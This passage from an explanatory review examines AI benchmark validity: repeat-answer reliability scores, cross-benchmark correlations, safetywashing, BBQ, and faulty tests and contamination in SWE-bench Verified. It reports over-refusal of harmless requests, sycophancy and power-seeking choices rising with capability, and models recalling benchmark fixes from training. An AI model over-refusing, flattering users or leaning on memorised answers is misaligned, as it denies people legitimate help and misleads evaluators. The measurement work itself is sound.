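where cⱼ is the number of correct answers, out of six, to question j. C(6, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from six, which is 15, and the product runs over the four questions. A question that the model gets right six times contributes 1. Five correct answers contribute 5/15, or a third, four contribute 1/15, and three or fewer contribute 0. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family therefore has 96% of single answers right but gets only 33% on the stricter score. The average over the 136 families was 86% for the five best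 models.

| Model | Single answers correct | Same question, four out of four | Whole family, sixteen out of sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues call the shortfall a reliability gap, but they don't mean reliability in the statistical sense. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly repeatable, yet scores zero for the whole family. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model failed all six times, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

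GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scores almost the same whether it has to answer a question correctly once or four times in a row. It fails about 2% of the questions, or roughly 11 of the 544, nearly every time. If each of these is in a different family, about 8% of the 136 families contain one, which is almost exactly how far the model's 92.4% score falls short of 100%. The shortfall mostly reflects a few persistent failures on particular variants. Weaker models such as Flash-Lite also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. This inconsistency matters even more for agents, which have to get many steps right in a row.

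Different models often fail the same variant. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed one version, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three versions had only 11 wrong answers in total. Kelly and colleagues had checked that the answer was unambiguous and the logic unchanged, but a change that makes nearly every model fail has probably made the question harder for them. The failure therefore isn't good evidence that the models answer equivalent questions inconsistently.

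Scores vary widely by type of question. Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra got 98.3% on the strict score, which suggests that rewording elementary problems now has little effect on the best models. In 8% of the wrong answers, though, the model still missed the detail that had changed, and either answered the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

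A model's settings also affect its score. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. The strict score also counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time and would have scored 67.4% without those refusals.

### The effect of choosing questions that models had failed

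Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and a variant only if it caused a failure in a group of seven. When a family had more variants than they needed, they usually dropped the one that models found easiest. The scores therefore apply to easy questions that a model had already got wrong in mid-2026, not to a random sample of all easy questions. The same models would almost certainly do better on everyday easy questions, but the benchmark cannot show how much better.

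The rule can admit questions that models nearly always get right. Suppose that each of the five models answers a question correctly 97% of the time, independently on each try. The chance of at least one failure in 20 tries is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. The benchmark could therefore include questions that models failed only by chance, alongside others that expose a lasting weakness. This helps to explain how newer models can score 97% on questions chosen for causing failures. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so they took no part in that first screening. Kelly and colleagues did later use answers from the evaluated models to check for faulty questions and choose which variants to drop. The newer models may also have inherited weaknesses from the ones used for screening.

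That could also affect comparisons between companies. Of the seven models used to select variants, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the questions will target Google's and Anthropic's models more than OpenAI's. OpenAI's models took three of the top four places, perhaps deservedly, but a more balanced selection would make the ranking more convincing.

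Choosing questions that models fail also tends to collect faulty ones, since a wrong answer key makes good models appear to fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this in VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about images for which ten people had each given an answer. At most three of the ten had given the official answer on 13% of all the questions, compared with 53% of the questions that every model failed. But a similar benchmark built from questions that had fooled models had fewer disputed answers than VQA v2, so the effect isn't inevitable.

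Kelly and colleagues removed questions that people found hard, then discarded 115 of the remaining 251 families for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. They later had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures of all 18 models, and it flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct. Any remaining faulty questions would matter most for the best models, which have few other failures.

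People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people tried each original once, without a calculator or other tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept it only if at least three answered correctly. On the originals in the final benchmark, the human test-takers were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' scores for single answers. Nobody tried the variants or answered a question more than once, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

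## Fifty-six benchmarks run on fifty-three models

A benchmark can measure something its makers did not intend, even if its answer key is perfect and its questions are fresh. Checking individual items may not reveal this, because a question that looks like a test of bias may depend mostly on careful reading. Comparing benchmarks can help, because tests of the same construct should rank models more similarly than tests of different constructs do.

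In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 56 benchmarks. They read the makers' descriptions of what each one measures, then ran the benchmarks on 53 models.

### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Two tests can also agree because they share a method. A multiple-choice test of reasoning and a multiple-choice test of refusal might rank models similarly because some models are better at multiple-choice questions. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out a way to tell whether tests agree because they measure the same construct or because they share a method. The researcher measures several constructs, which the paper calls traits, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. The numbers in this example are invented.

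| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Refusal, multiple choice | Reasoning, free answer | Refusal, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.35 | (0.88) | | |
| Reasoning, free answer | 0.70 | 0.15 | (0.86) | |
| Refusal, free answer | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.85) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics paper that uses the matrix, lists rules for reading it. The figures in brackets are the tests' reliabilities, and they should be the highest in the table. The correlations between tests of the same construct by different methods should be the next highest. Here they are 0.70 for reasoning and 0.65 for refusal, both well above the correlations between different constructs, even where the format is the same (0.35 and 0.30).

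The table also shows that format has a modest effect in this example. Reasoning and refusal correlate at 0.30 to 0.35 when the tests share a format, and at 0.10 to 0.15 when they do not. If instead the two multiple-choice tests correlated at 0.80 and the two reasoning tests at 0.20, the scores would mainly reflect how well models handle each format.

AI benchmarks seldom come in sets like this, which test every construct in every format, so Desai and colleagues compared averages over the pairs that exist.

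### Choosing labels and running the models

They took most of their benchmarks from SafetyPrompts, a review of safety tests, and from HELM, a large study that ran many models on the same tests. They left out benchmarks that needed human graders or more than one exchange with the model. Of the 56 they chose, 17 test capabilities and 39 test safety.

Benchmark makers describe their constructs in different ways, so Desai and colleagues gave each benchmark a label. They noted the makers' wording, used HELM's category if there was one, and otherwise grouped similar descriptions. For example, they gave the label "safety detection" both to a benchmark whose makers wrote of "safety discrimination capabilities" and to one whose makers wrote of a "content safety dataset". The capability labels are reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The safety labels are refusal, over-refusal, safety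 detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias.

The 53 models come from 31 families, and the open ones range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Desai and colleagues gave each model at most about 1,000 items per benchmark, without worked examples, and usually told it to reply with only a letter or a short answer. They limited output on multiple-choice items to five tokens (word fragments). Models that can reason only in their visible answer therefore had no room to work through a problem, which may have made some reasoning items more like tests of recall.

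To compare two benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two benchmarks, and n is the number of models. ρ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when they are exactly opposite. With three models, swapping the top two makes Σ d² equal to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5.

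Desai and colleagues then excluded eight benchmarks. Four were saturated, meaning the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the range of possible scores. On the other four, answer format seemed to affect the ranking more than ability did. Three of the models and 14 of the benchmarks also appear in HELM, and the three models ranked in a different order there on the four benchmarks with the apparent format problem.

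One of the benchmarks, bAbI, is a set of short puzzles. The instructions were to answer in a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 items is a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions got these items wrong, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52.

The average correlation with HELM was 0.25 for the four format-sensitive benchmarks and 0.74 for the ten that passed. This check is coarse because it used only three models. It also covered only a quarter of the benchmarks, so some of the others may have similar problems.

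### One ability or two

The 48 remaining benchmarks form 1,128 pairs. A ranking uses only each model's total score, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks with simple right-or-wrong items. They used item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item at the same time. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

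P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and at two units it is 88%.

For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the results and fitted two versions of this formula to the rest. One version gives each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gives it a separate ability for each. They then used both versions to predict the hidden results.

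They measured the accuracy of the predictions with a number called the AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guesswork gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. The quantity of interest is the gain from using two abilities:

ΔAUC = AUC(two abilities) − AUC(one ability)

A model that refuses almost every request will do very well on a refusal benchmark, which contains harmful requests, and very badly on an over-refusal benchmark, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. A single ability has to be a compromise between the two results, so it will predict both poorly. Two abilities can fit both results, so ΔAUC will be large. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, a second ability should add almost nothing.

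### Agreement within and between labels

Capability benchmarks with the same label usually ranked the models similarly. Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. Many pairs of refusal, safety-detection and bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The individual answers also fit this pattern, as adding a second ability raised the AUC by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label but by only 0.012 for capability benchmarks.

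| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from a second ability |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Reasoning and knowledge were hardly distinguishable. When Desai and colleagues paired a reasoning benchmark with a knowledge benchmark, a second ability helped explain the scores less than when they paired two reasoning benchmarks. The rankings showed the same lack of distinction among capability tests in general, since two tests with different labels correlated as strongly, on average, as two with the same label, except for summarisation.

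The published intervals around these gains are narrow, often about a thousandth either way. But Desai and colleagues calculated them by resampling items, so the intervals do not measure how much the results would change with a different set of models.

Refusal and over-refusal were clearly different. Their average correlation was −0.42, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Adding a second ability produced a larger gain for this pair than for any other pair of labels. Desai and colleagues point out that researchers created over-refusal tests to catch a failing that refusal tests cannot detect, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on refusal tests.

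However, the result does not show that refusal and over-refusal are separate traits. A one-parameter model with a single ability cannot represent an inverse relationship, so two perfectly opposite benchmarks would also produce a large gain. For this reason, Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability tests, but they do not describe doing this for over-refusal.

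In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models and looked for a small number of factors that could account for the scores. They found evidence of a single underlying tendency, which they call refusal strictness, with two refusal tests (HarmBench and SORRY-Bench) at one end and an over-refusal test at the other. Developers still need both kinds of test, because a good model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

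HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 in that study. Some refusal tests therefore agree closely, even though agreement across the whole group is weak.

### Shared format and shared construct

Desai and colleagues ran a test on the bias benchmarks similar to Campbell and Fiske's original design. Several of these benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. If the scores measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, scores for different groups on the same benchmark had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

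They also examined scoring, comparing reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in three formats: multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, and free answers graded by another model. They used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a label and whether they shared a format. Both helped, but format had the larger coefficient (0.275, against 0.138 for the label). When they distinguished only between model-graded benchmarks and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the label disappeared.

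The second version is weaker evidence than it appears because format and construct almost coincide in this group. A model grades all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so separating benchmarks by grader is nearly the same as separating refusal from everything else. Every pair of a reasoning test and a comprehension test therefore counts as having the same format but different labels. Capability tests tend to give similar results whatever their labels, so these pairs raise the coefficient for format even if format has no effect.

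The exception, SG-Bench, tests refusal in two ways. Its multiple-choice version ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the refusal tests with free answers. This is consistent with an effect of format, but it is only one benchmark.

The results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues may contain a similar effect. One of their three factors, which they named "contextual harm", links AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with a benchmark of health questions. These are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching the answer for certain strings of text, so the factor might reflect how models word their refusals.

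### Safety scores that follow capability

Benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts. The average difference was 0.04, and Desai and colleagues ignored whether the correlations were positive or negative.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had studied this link in more detail. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put them on a common scale. Their general capability score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. It accounted for 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, counting safer behaviour as a higher score.

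| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

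For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA track general capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test does. On the last two benchmarks, more capable models behaved worse.

ETHICS can still be a good test of moral knowledge despite its high correlation with capability, since more capable models may know more about ethics. But a higher score is not evidence that safety work had any effect, and Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents greater capability as progress on safety. They suggest that tests of what a model knows about ethics may correlate with capability more closely than tests of how it behaves, but they advise measuring the correlation each time instead of relying on that distinction.

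The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of questions. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Ren and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU in two ways. The Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the results, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A measure that only compares confidence with accuracy had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly, so it mostly reflects accuracy when researchers use it to compare models.

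WMDP, which Desai and colleagues labelled "unsafe behaviour", consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons. A model that knows more biology and chemistry will answer more of them correctly and so appear less safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it declines to share it.

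### BBQ, a test of bias that ranks models by capability

Each item in BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, contains a description of a social situation and a question about the people in it. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct response is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have failed to detect that the information is missing. In other items, the passage contains the answer, so the model only has to find it.

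An earlier factor analysis of HELM scores by Ryan Burnell and colleagues had grouped BBQ with reasoning tests. To check this, Desai and colleagues calculated a relabelling statistic:

R = (mean |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks) − (mean |ρ| with other bias benchmarks)

The vertical bars mean that the sign of each correlation is ignored, so a positive R means that the benchmark ranks models more as reasoning tests do, or more in the reverse order. For BBQ's accuracy score, R was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. R was also positive both for models released before October 2024 (0.12) and for those released later (0.18), so old, weak models do not explain the result.

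They applied the same test to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark that they expected to keep its label. Its R was between −0.62 and −0.52 for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, so the statistic does not make every safety test look like a capability test.

Another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, looked more like a knowledge benchmark (R = 0.14, interval 0.05 to 0.24). Models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and they score worse if their predictions differ between groups. A model with knowledge of real income differences may show larger gaps and so score worse, which would explain why the test's correlation with knowledge is strong but negative.

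The result for BBQ could reflect general capability just as easily as reasoning, because reasoning and knowledge tests rank the models in much the same way. The other bias benchmarks also agree poorly with one another. That makes a positive R easier to reach, because even a moderate correlation with reasoning tests can exceed the average correlation with bias tests.

BBQ's accuracy score also averages two different halves. Ren and colleagues analysed the halves separately and found a correlation with capability of −0.37 when the passage leaves the answer open and 0.77 when it gives the answer. In their sample, the link with capability came from the items that need only careful reading. Desai and colleagues combined the halves for this test, so their result does not show whether the same is true of newer models, but calculating R for each half would.

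This limits what buyers can learn from developers' own reports. Desai and colleagues checked the documents published with 11 recent models. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. Developers less often report BBQ's separate bias score. A higher accuracy score could mean that a model relies less on stereotypes, reads more carefully, or both.

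### Broad labels and constructs with many dimensions

All of these comparisons depend on labels that Desai and colleagues chose, many of which are broad. "Unsafe behaviour", for example, covers WMDP, a test of sycophancy and a set of questions about advanced AI risks such as power-seeking. There is little reason to expect scores on these to correlate, so a low correlation is not a sign that any of them is badly made. Different labels would have produced different averages, and Desai and colleagues did not report how much the results would change if someone else had assigned the labels.

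Some constructs may also have several dimensions that don't correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up scores for five signs, and the total can be useful even if those scores don't correlate. The researchers therefore don't treat weak agreement among safety benchmarks as proof of poor construction.

Even a single benchmark can combine several tendencies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined published results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. The items include direct harmful requests, requests placed in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid some of the results and compared how well different statistical models predicted them, using log-loss, which is lower when predictions are better.

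With one ability, and items that could differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak models, the log-loss was 0.470. With three abilities, one for each kind of request, it was 0.258. The geometric mean of the probability given to the actual result therefore rose from about 63% to 77%. Keeping one ability but also giving each item a minimum pass rate lowered the log-loss to 0.322, which was still worse than with three abilities. A model's willingness to reproduce protected text is therefore probably a poor guide to how it handles other harmful requests.

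The one-parameter formula adds a further complication, because it assumes that every item separates strong from weak models equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption on their eight safety benchmarks and rejected it for all of them. They preferred a formula with a second parameter for each item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Its value varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

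Such differences can affect the comparison between one ability and two. If two benchmarks measure the same construct but the items in one have larger values of a, estimating a separate ability for each benchmark can let the estimates spread out more on the one with larger values, which improves the predictions. ΔAUC can then be positive even though there is only one construct. This is another reason not to read much into small gains such as 0.011 or 0.016. The gain of 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal is harder to explain this way, especially as their rankings also tend to run in opposite directions.

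### General ability and the size of models

One possible reason so many benchmarks agree is that larger models with more training tend to do better on almost everything, so tests of two different abilities can still put the models in the same order. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one ability may dominate because language models share the same basic training, predicting text from the internet. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for a general factor of this kind.

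Ryan Kearns, who co-wrote the 2025 review of 445 benchmarks, investigated the role of model size in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The thesis uses the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The average rank correlation between two groups of tasks was 0.64. Kearns then estimated how well a model of each size should do on each group, subtracted that from its actual score and correlated what was left. The average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between groups, but most of it remains. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale, because it leaves out the amount and quality of the training data.

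The thesis goes on to combine two existing approaches. Factor analysis, which is common in psychology, looks for hidden abilities behind the scores and allows for measurement error, but it ignores the size of the model. Scaling laws predict scores from size, but the version that Kearns compared makes no allowance for measurement error. The combined model has the form

B′ = L(w log n) + E

where B′ stands for the scores after a transformation that allows for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between ability and score. The number of parameters is n, and w describes how strongly each ability grows with size. L describes how much each group of tasks depends on each ability, and E is the error.

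In an ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share and was closely related to model size. In the combined model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant general factor was a stand-in for size.

The thesis's own results cast doubt on that explanation. Kearns also fitted a version that used the transformed scores but left out size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor split up even without size in the model, so the transformation seems to be responsible. All three factors in the combined model are also still related to size.

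Kearns then tested whether the abilities estimated from 18 groups of tasks could predict the best scores on the nineteenth. The combined model did better than the existing scaling-law method on 12 of the 19 groups, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one group of tasks about sequences of events. Modelling size and measurement error together is sensible, but these data do not show that it predicts scores better.

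Model size could also matter in Desai and colleagues' data, since their largest open model has more than a thousand times as many parameters as their smallest. Across such a wide range, knowledge and reasoning scores would probably rise together even if they measured different abilities. Desai and colleagues suggest subtracting the first principal component from each benchmark's results and repeating the analysis. Until someone does, their finding about reasoning and knowledge applies to a mixture of weak and strong models. Someone choosing between two leading models, which are much closer in general ability, might still find that one is better at reasoning and the other has more knowledge.

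## SWE-bench: checking whether the coding tasks are fair

Programmers can usually fix a software fault in several ways, so coding benchmarks run the code that a model writes instead of comparing it with an answer key. They grade it with unit tests, short programs that call part of the software and check the result. A unit test can fail a correct fix (a false rejection) or pass a faulty one (a false acceptance). Researchers have found both errors in SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, and in its two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

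### From a bug report to a hidden test

The tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user of a project reports a fault or asks for a change in a post called an issue. A programmer then submits a pull request, which contains a fix and usually some new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code. Each task is based on an issue resolved in this way. An agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of edits to the code. It sees neither the tests nor the original fix, which researchers call the gold patch.

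OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that two groups of tests decide the result. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the gold patch, and check that the agent's patch has not broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if its patch passes every test in both groups.

However, programmers wrote the first group of tests to confirm one particular fix. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue describes a function that ignores a setting called "copy". The project's programmers decided to phase the setting out, so their test checks for a warning whose exact wording they chose in a discussion the agent can't see. An agent that made the setting work would fail the test.

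### The filter of 2024

OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how much its models could do without supervision, and worked with the benchmark's makers to remove unfair tasks. They had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how unclear the issue was, and again for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. The developers marked 38.3% of the tasks as unclear and 61.1% as having unfair tests, and the filter removed 68.3% in total. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so and named the set SWE-bench Verified.

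GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the filter removed unfair tasks rather than just hard ones.

### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It covered 138 tasks that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

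| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they insist on details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for functions that the issue never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. Pylint can also draw diagrams of a program's structure, and the issue is a request for these diagrams to show the types written in the code. The gold patch does this with a new helper function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports the function by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent produces correct diagrams but gives its helper a different name, the test file fails to load and the agent fails the task.

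The example of tests that are too wide comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. One of its functions solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), where xⁿ and a must leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original pull request fixed this fault and two others. The agent is told only about the first, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault described but failed the tests for the other two.

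OpenAI's summary describes all 82 tasks as having tests that reject correct solutions. Its breakdown supports that for only 75 of them, or 54.3% of the 138 tasks audited, and doesn't specify what was wrong with the other seven.

### How much of the benchmark is affected

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If the engineers judged correctly, this is a minimum, because they did not review the other 362 tasks. Some of those may have strict tests that o3 happened to pass, or weak tests that accept faulty patches, which an audit of failures can't detect. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time.

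*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, had earlier estimated a much lower error rate of 5% to 10%. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid. If the same share of all 85 were invalid, that would be about 30 tasks, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying the 35% also to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved brought the total to 10%.

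OpenAI's reviewers examined more tasks and also found faults in a larger share of them, so the number of tasks explains only part of the difference. The difference in shares is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of a 35% share of 40 tasks is about 7.5 points. Brand and Denain weren't lenient either, since they wanted an upper limit and counted one task as invalid because its issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. Six reviewers are more likely to notice a fault than one or two, though they may also agree to call a minor problem serious.

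Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks to avoid the problem of looking only at difficult ones. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each issue and its tests and assess whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models' answers were no. They measured the method's accuracy on 206 tasks for which they already had evidence of whether the tests were too strict. It flagged 100 of the 112 tasks that people had found too strict, and 4 of the 94 that both reviewers and agents had treated as sound.

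On SWE-bench Verified, the two models flagged 117 tasks, or 23.4%. A standard correction allows for their mistakes:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of strict tasks that the method catches (100/112, or 89.3%) and f is the share of sound tasks that it wrongly flags (4/94, or 4.3%). The result is 22.5%, so the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. But the 206 tasks were clear cases, and the method may be less accurate on borderline ones.

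In one of the flagged tasks, a date field in the web framework Django crashes when a user enters a very large year. The issue specifies only that the crash should be fixed, but the test requires the exact output "0-0-0". A fix that returned the values the user typed, as Django already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

### Loosening the tests and grading again

The 30 leading submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. Unfair tests could explain this gap, but the models might have flagged tasks that were simply more difficult. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the flagged tasks' tests, removing only requirements that the issue leaves open. The old code still had to fail the edited tests, and the gold patch and the agents' patches that had passed before still had to pass them. The researchers then regraded 2,186 patches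 that had failed the original tests without breaking anything else. Of these, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

Looser tests will pass more patches even if the original tests were fair. To see how many, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of those came from five tasks. The researchers inspected some of the patches and found that, in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Loosening can therefore let incomplete patches pass, and some of the 61% may be wrong too. When the model was free to leave tests unchanged and did not see the judges' findings, it changed none of the 79 tasks and loosened 82 of the 108 flagged ones. The same model had already served as one of the judges, so this result is weaker support than it seems.

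If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu present these gains as upper limits. They also describe SWE-ABS, a project that made the tests stricter where they had missed faulty code. About 20% of the previously accepted patches from the top 30 submissions failed the stricter tests. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are thus lowered by tests that reject correct code and raised by tests that accept faulty code. They also don't show whether a project's maintainers would want the code.

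### Signs that models have seen the fixes

Contamination is hard to avoid on a benchmark made from public code. Brand and Denain report that nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Models have probably trained on these projects, including the fixes.

OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced such a parameter in about version 4.1.

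To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about every task, and another model to check whether their replies contained details missing from the prompts. All three reproduced parts of some issues or gold patches. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one issue and its fix when given only the task's ID.

The example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is less persuasive. The model reproduced a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the gold patch deletes these lines. They were in the old code, so the model could have learned them without seeing the fix, and an agent working on the task would see them anyway. OpenAI also gives examples without saying how many tasks were affected, so its probe shows that the models had seen some of the material but not how much this raised their scores.

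Other researchers have measured how often a model can name the file that needs changing without seeing the project. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 53% on code from elsewhere. The second figure shows how much a model can infer from the issue alone. The difference suggests that the models were familiar with the benchmark's projects, though a model may know how Django's files are arranged without remembering any particular fix.

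Another method is to compare the patches that pass with the gold patches. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer coding benchmark, did this for its own tasks and found too little overlap to suggest word-for-word copying. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model might remember which function to change but write different code.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that comparisons between scores on old and new tasks, such as the one Zhang's team made with GSM8K and GSM1k, are harder to interpret when nobody has matched the two sets. It also treats contamination and faulty tests as separate problems, because a new task can have poor tests and a task with excellent tests can appear in the training data. In SWE-bench Verified, though, one problem makes the other worse, because a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass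 the pylint task, while a model that works only from the issue will probably fail it.

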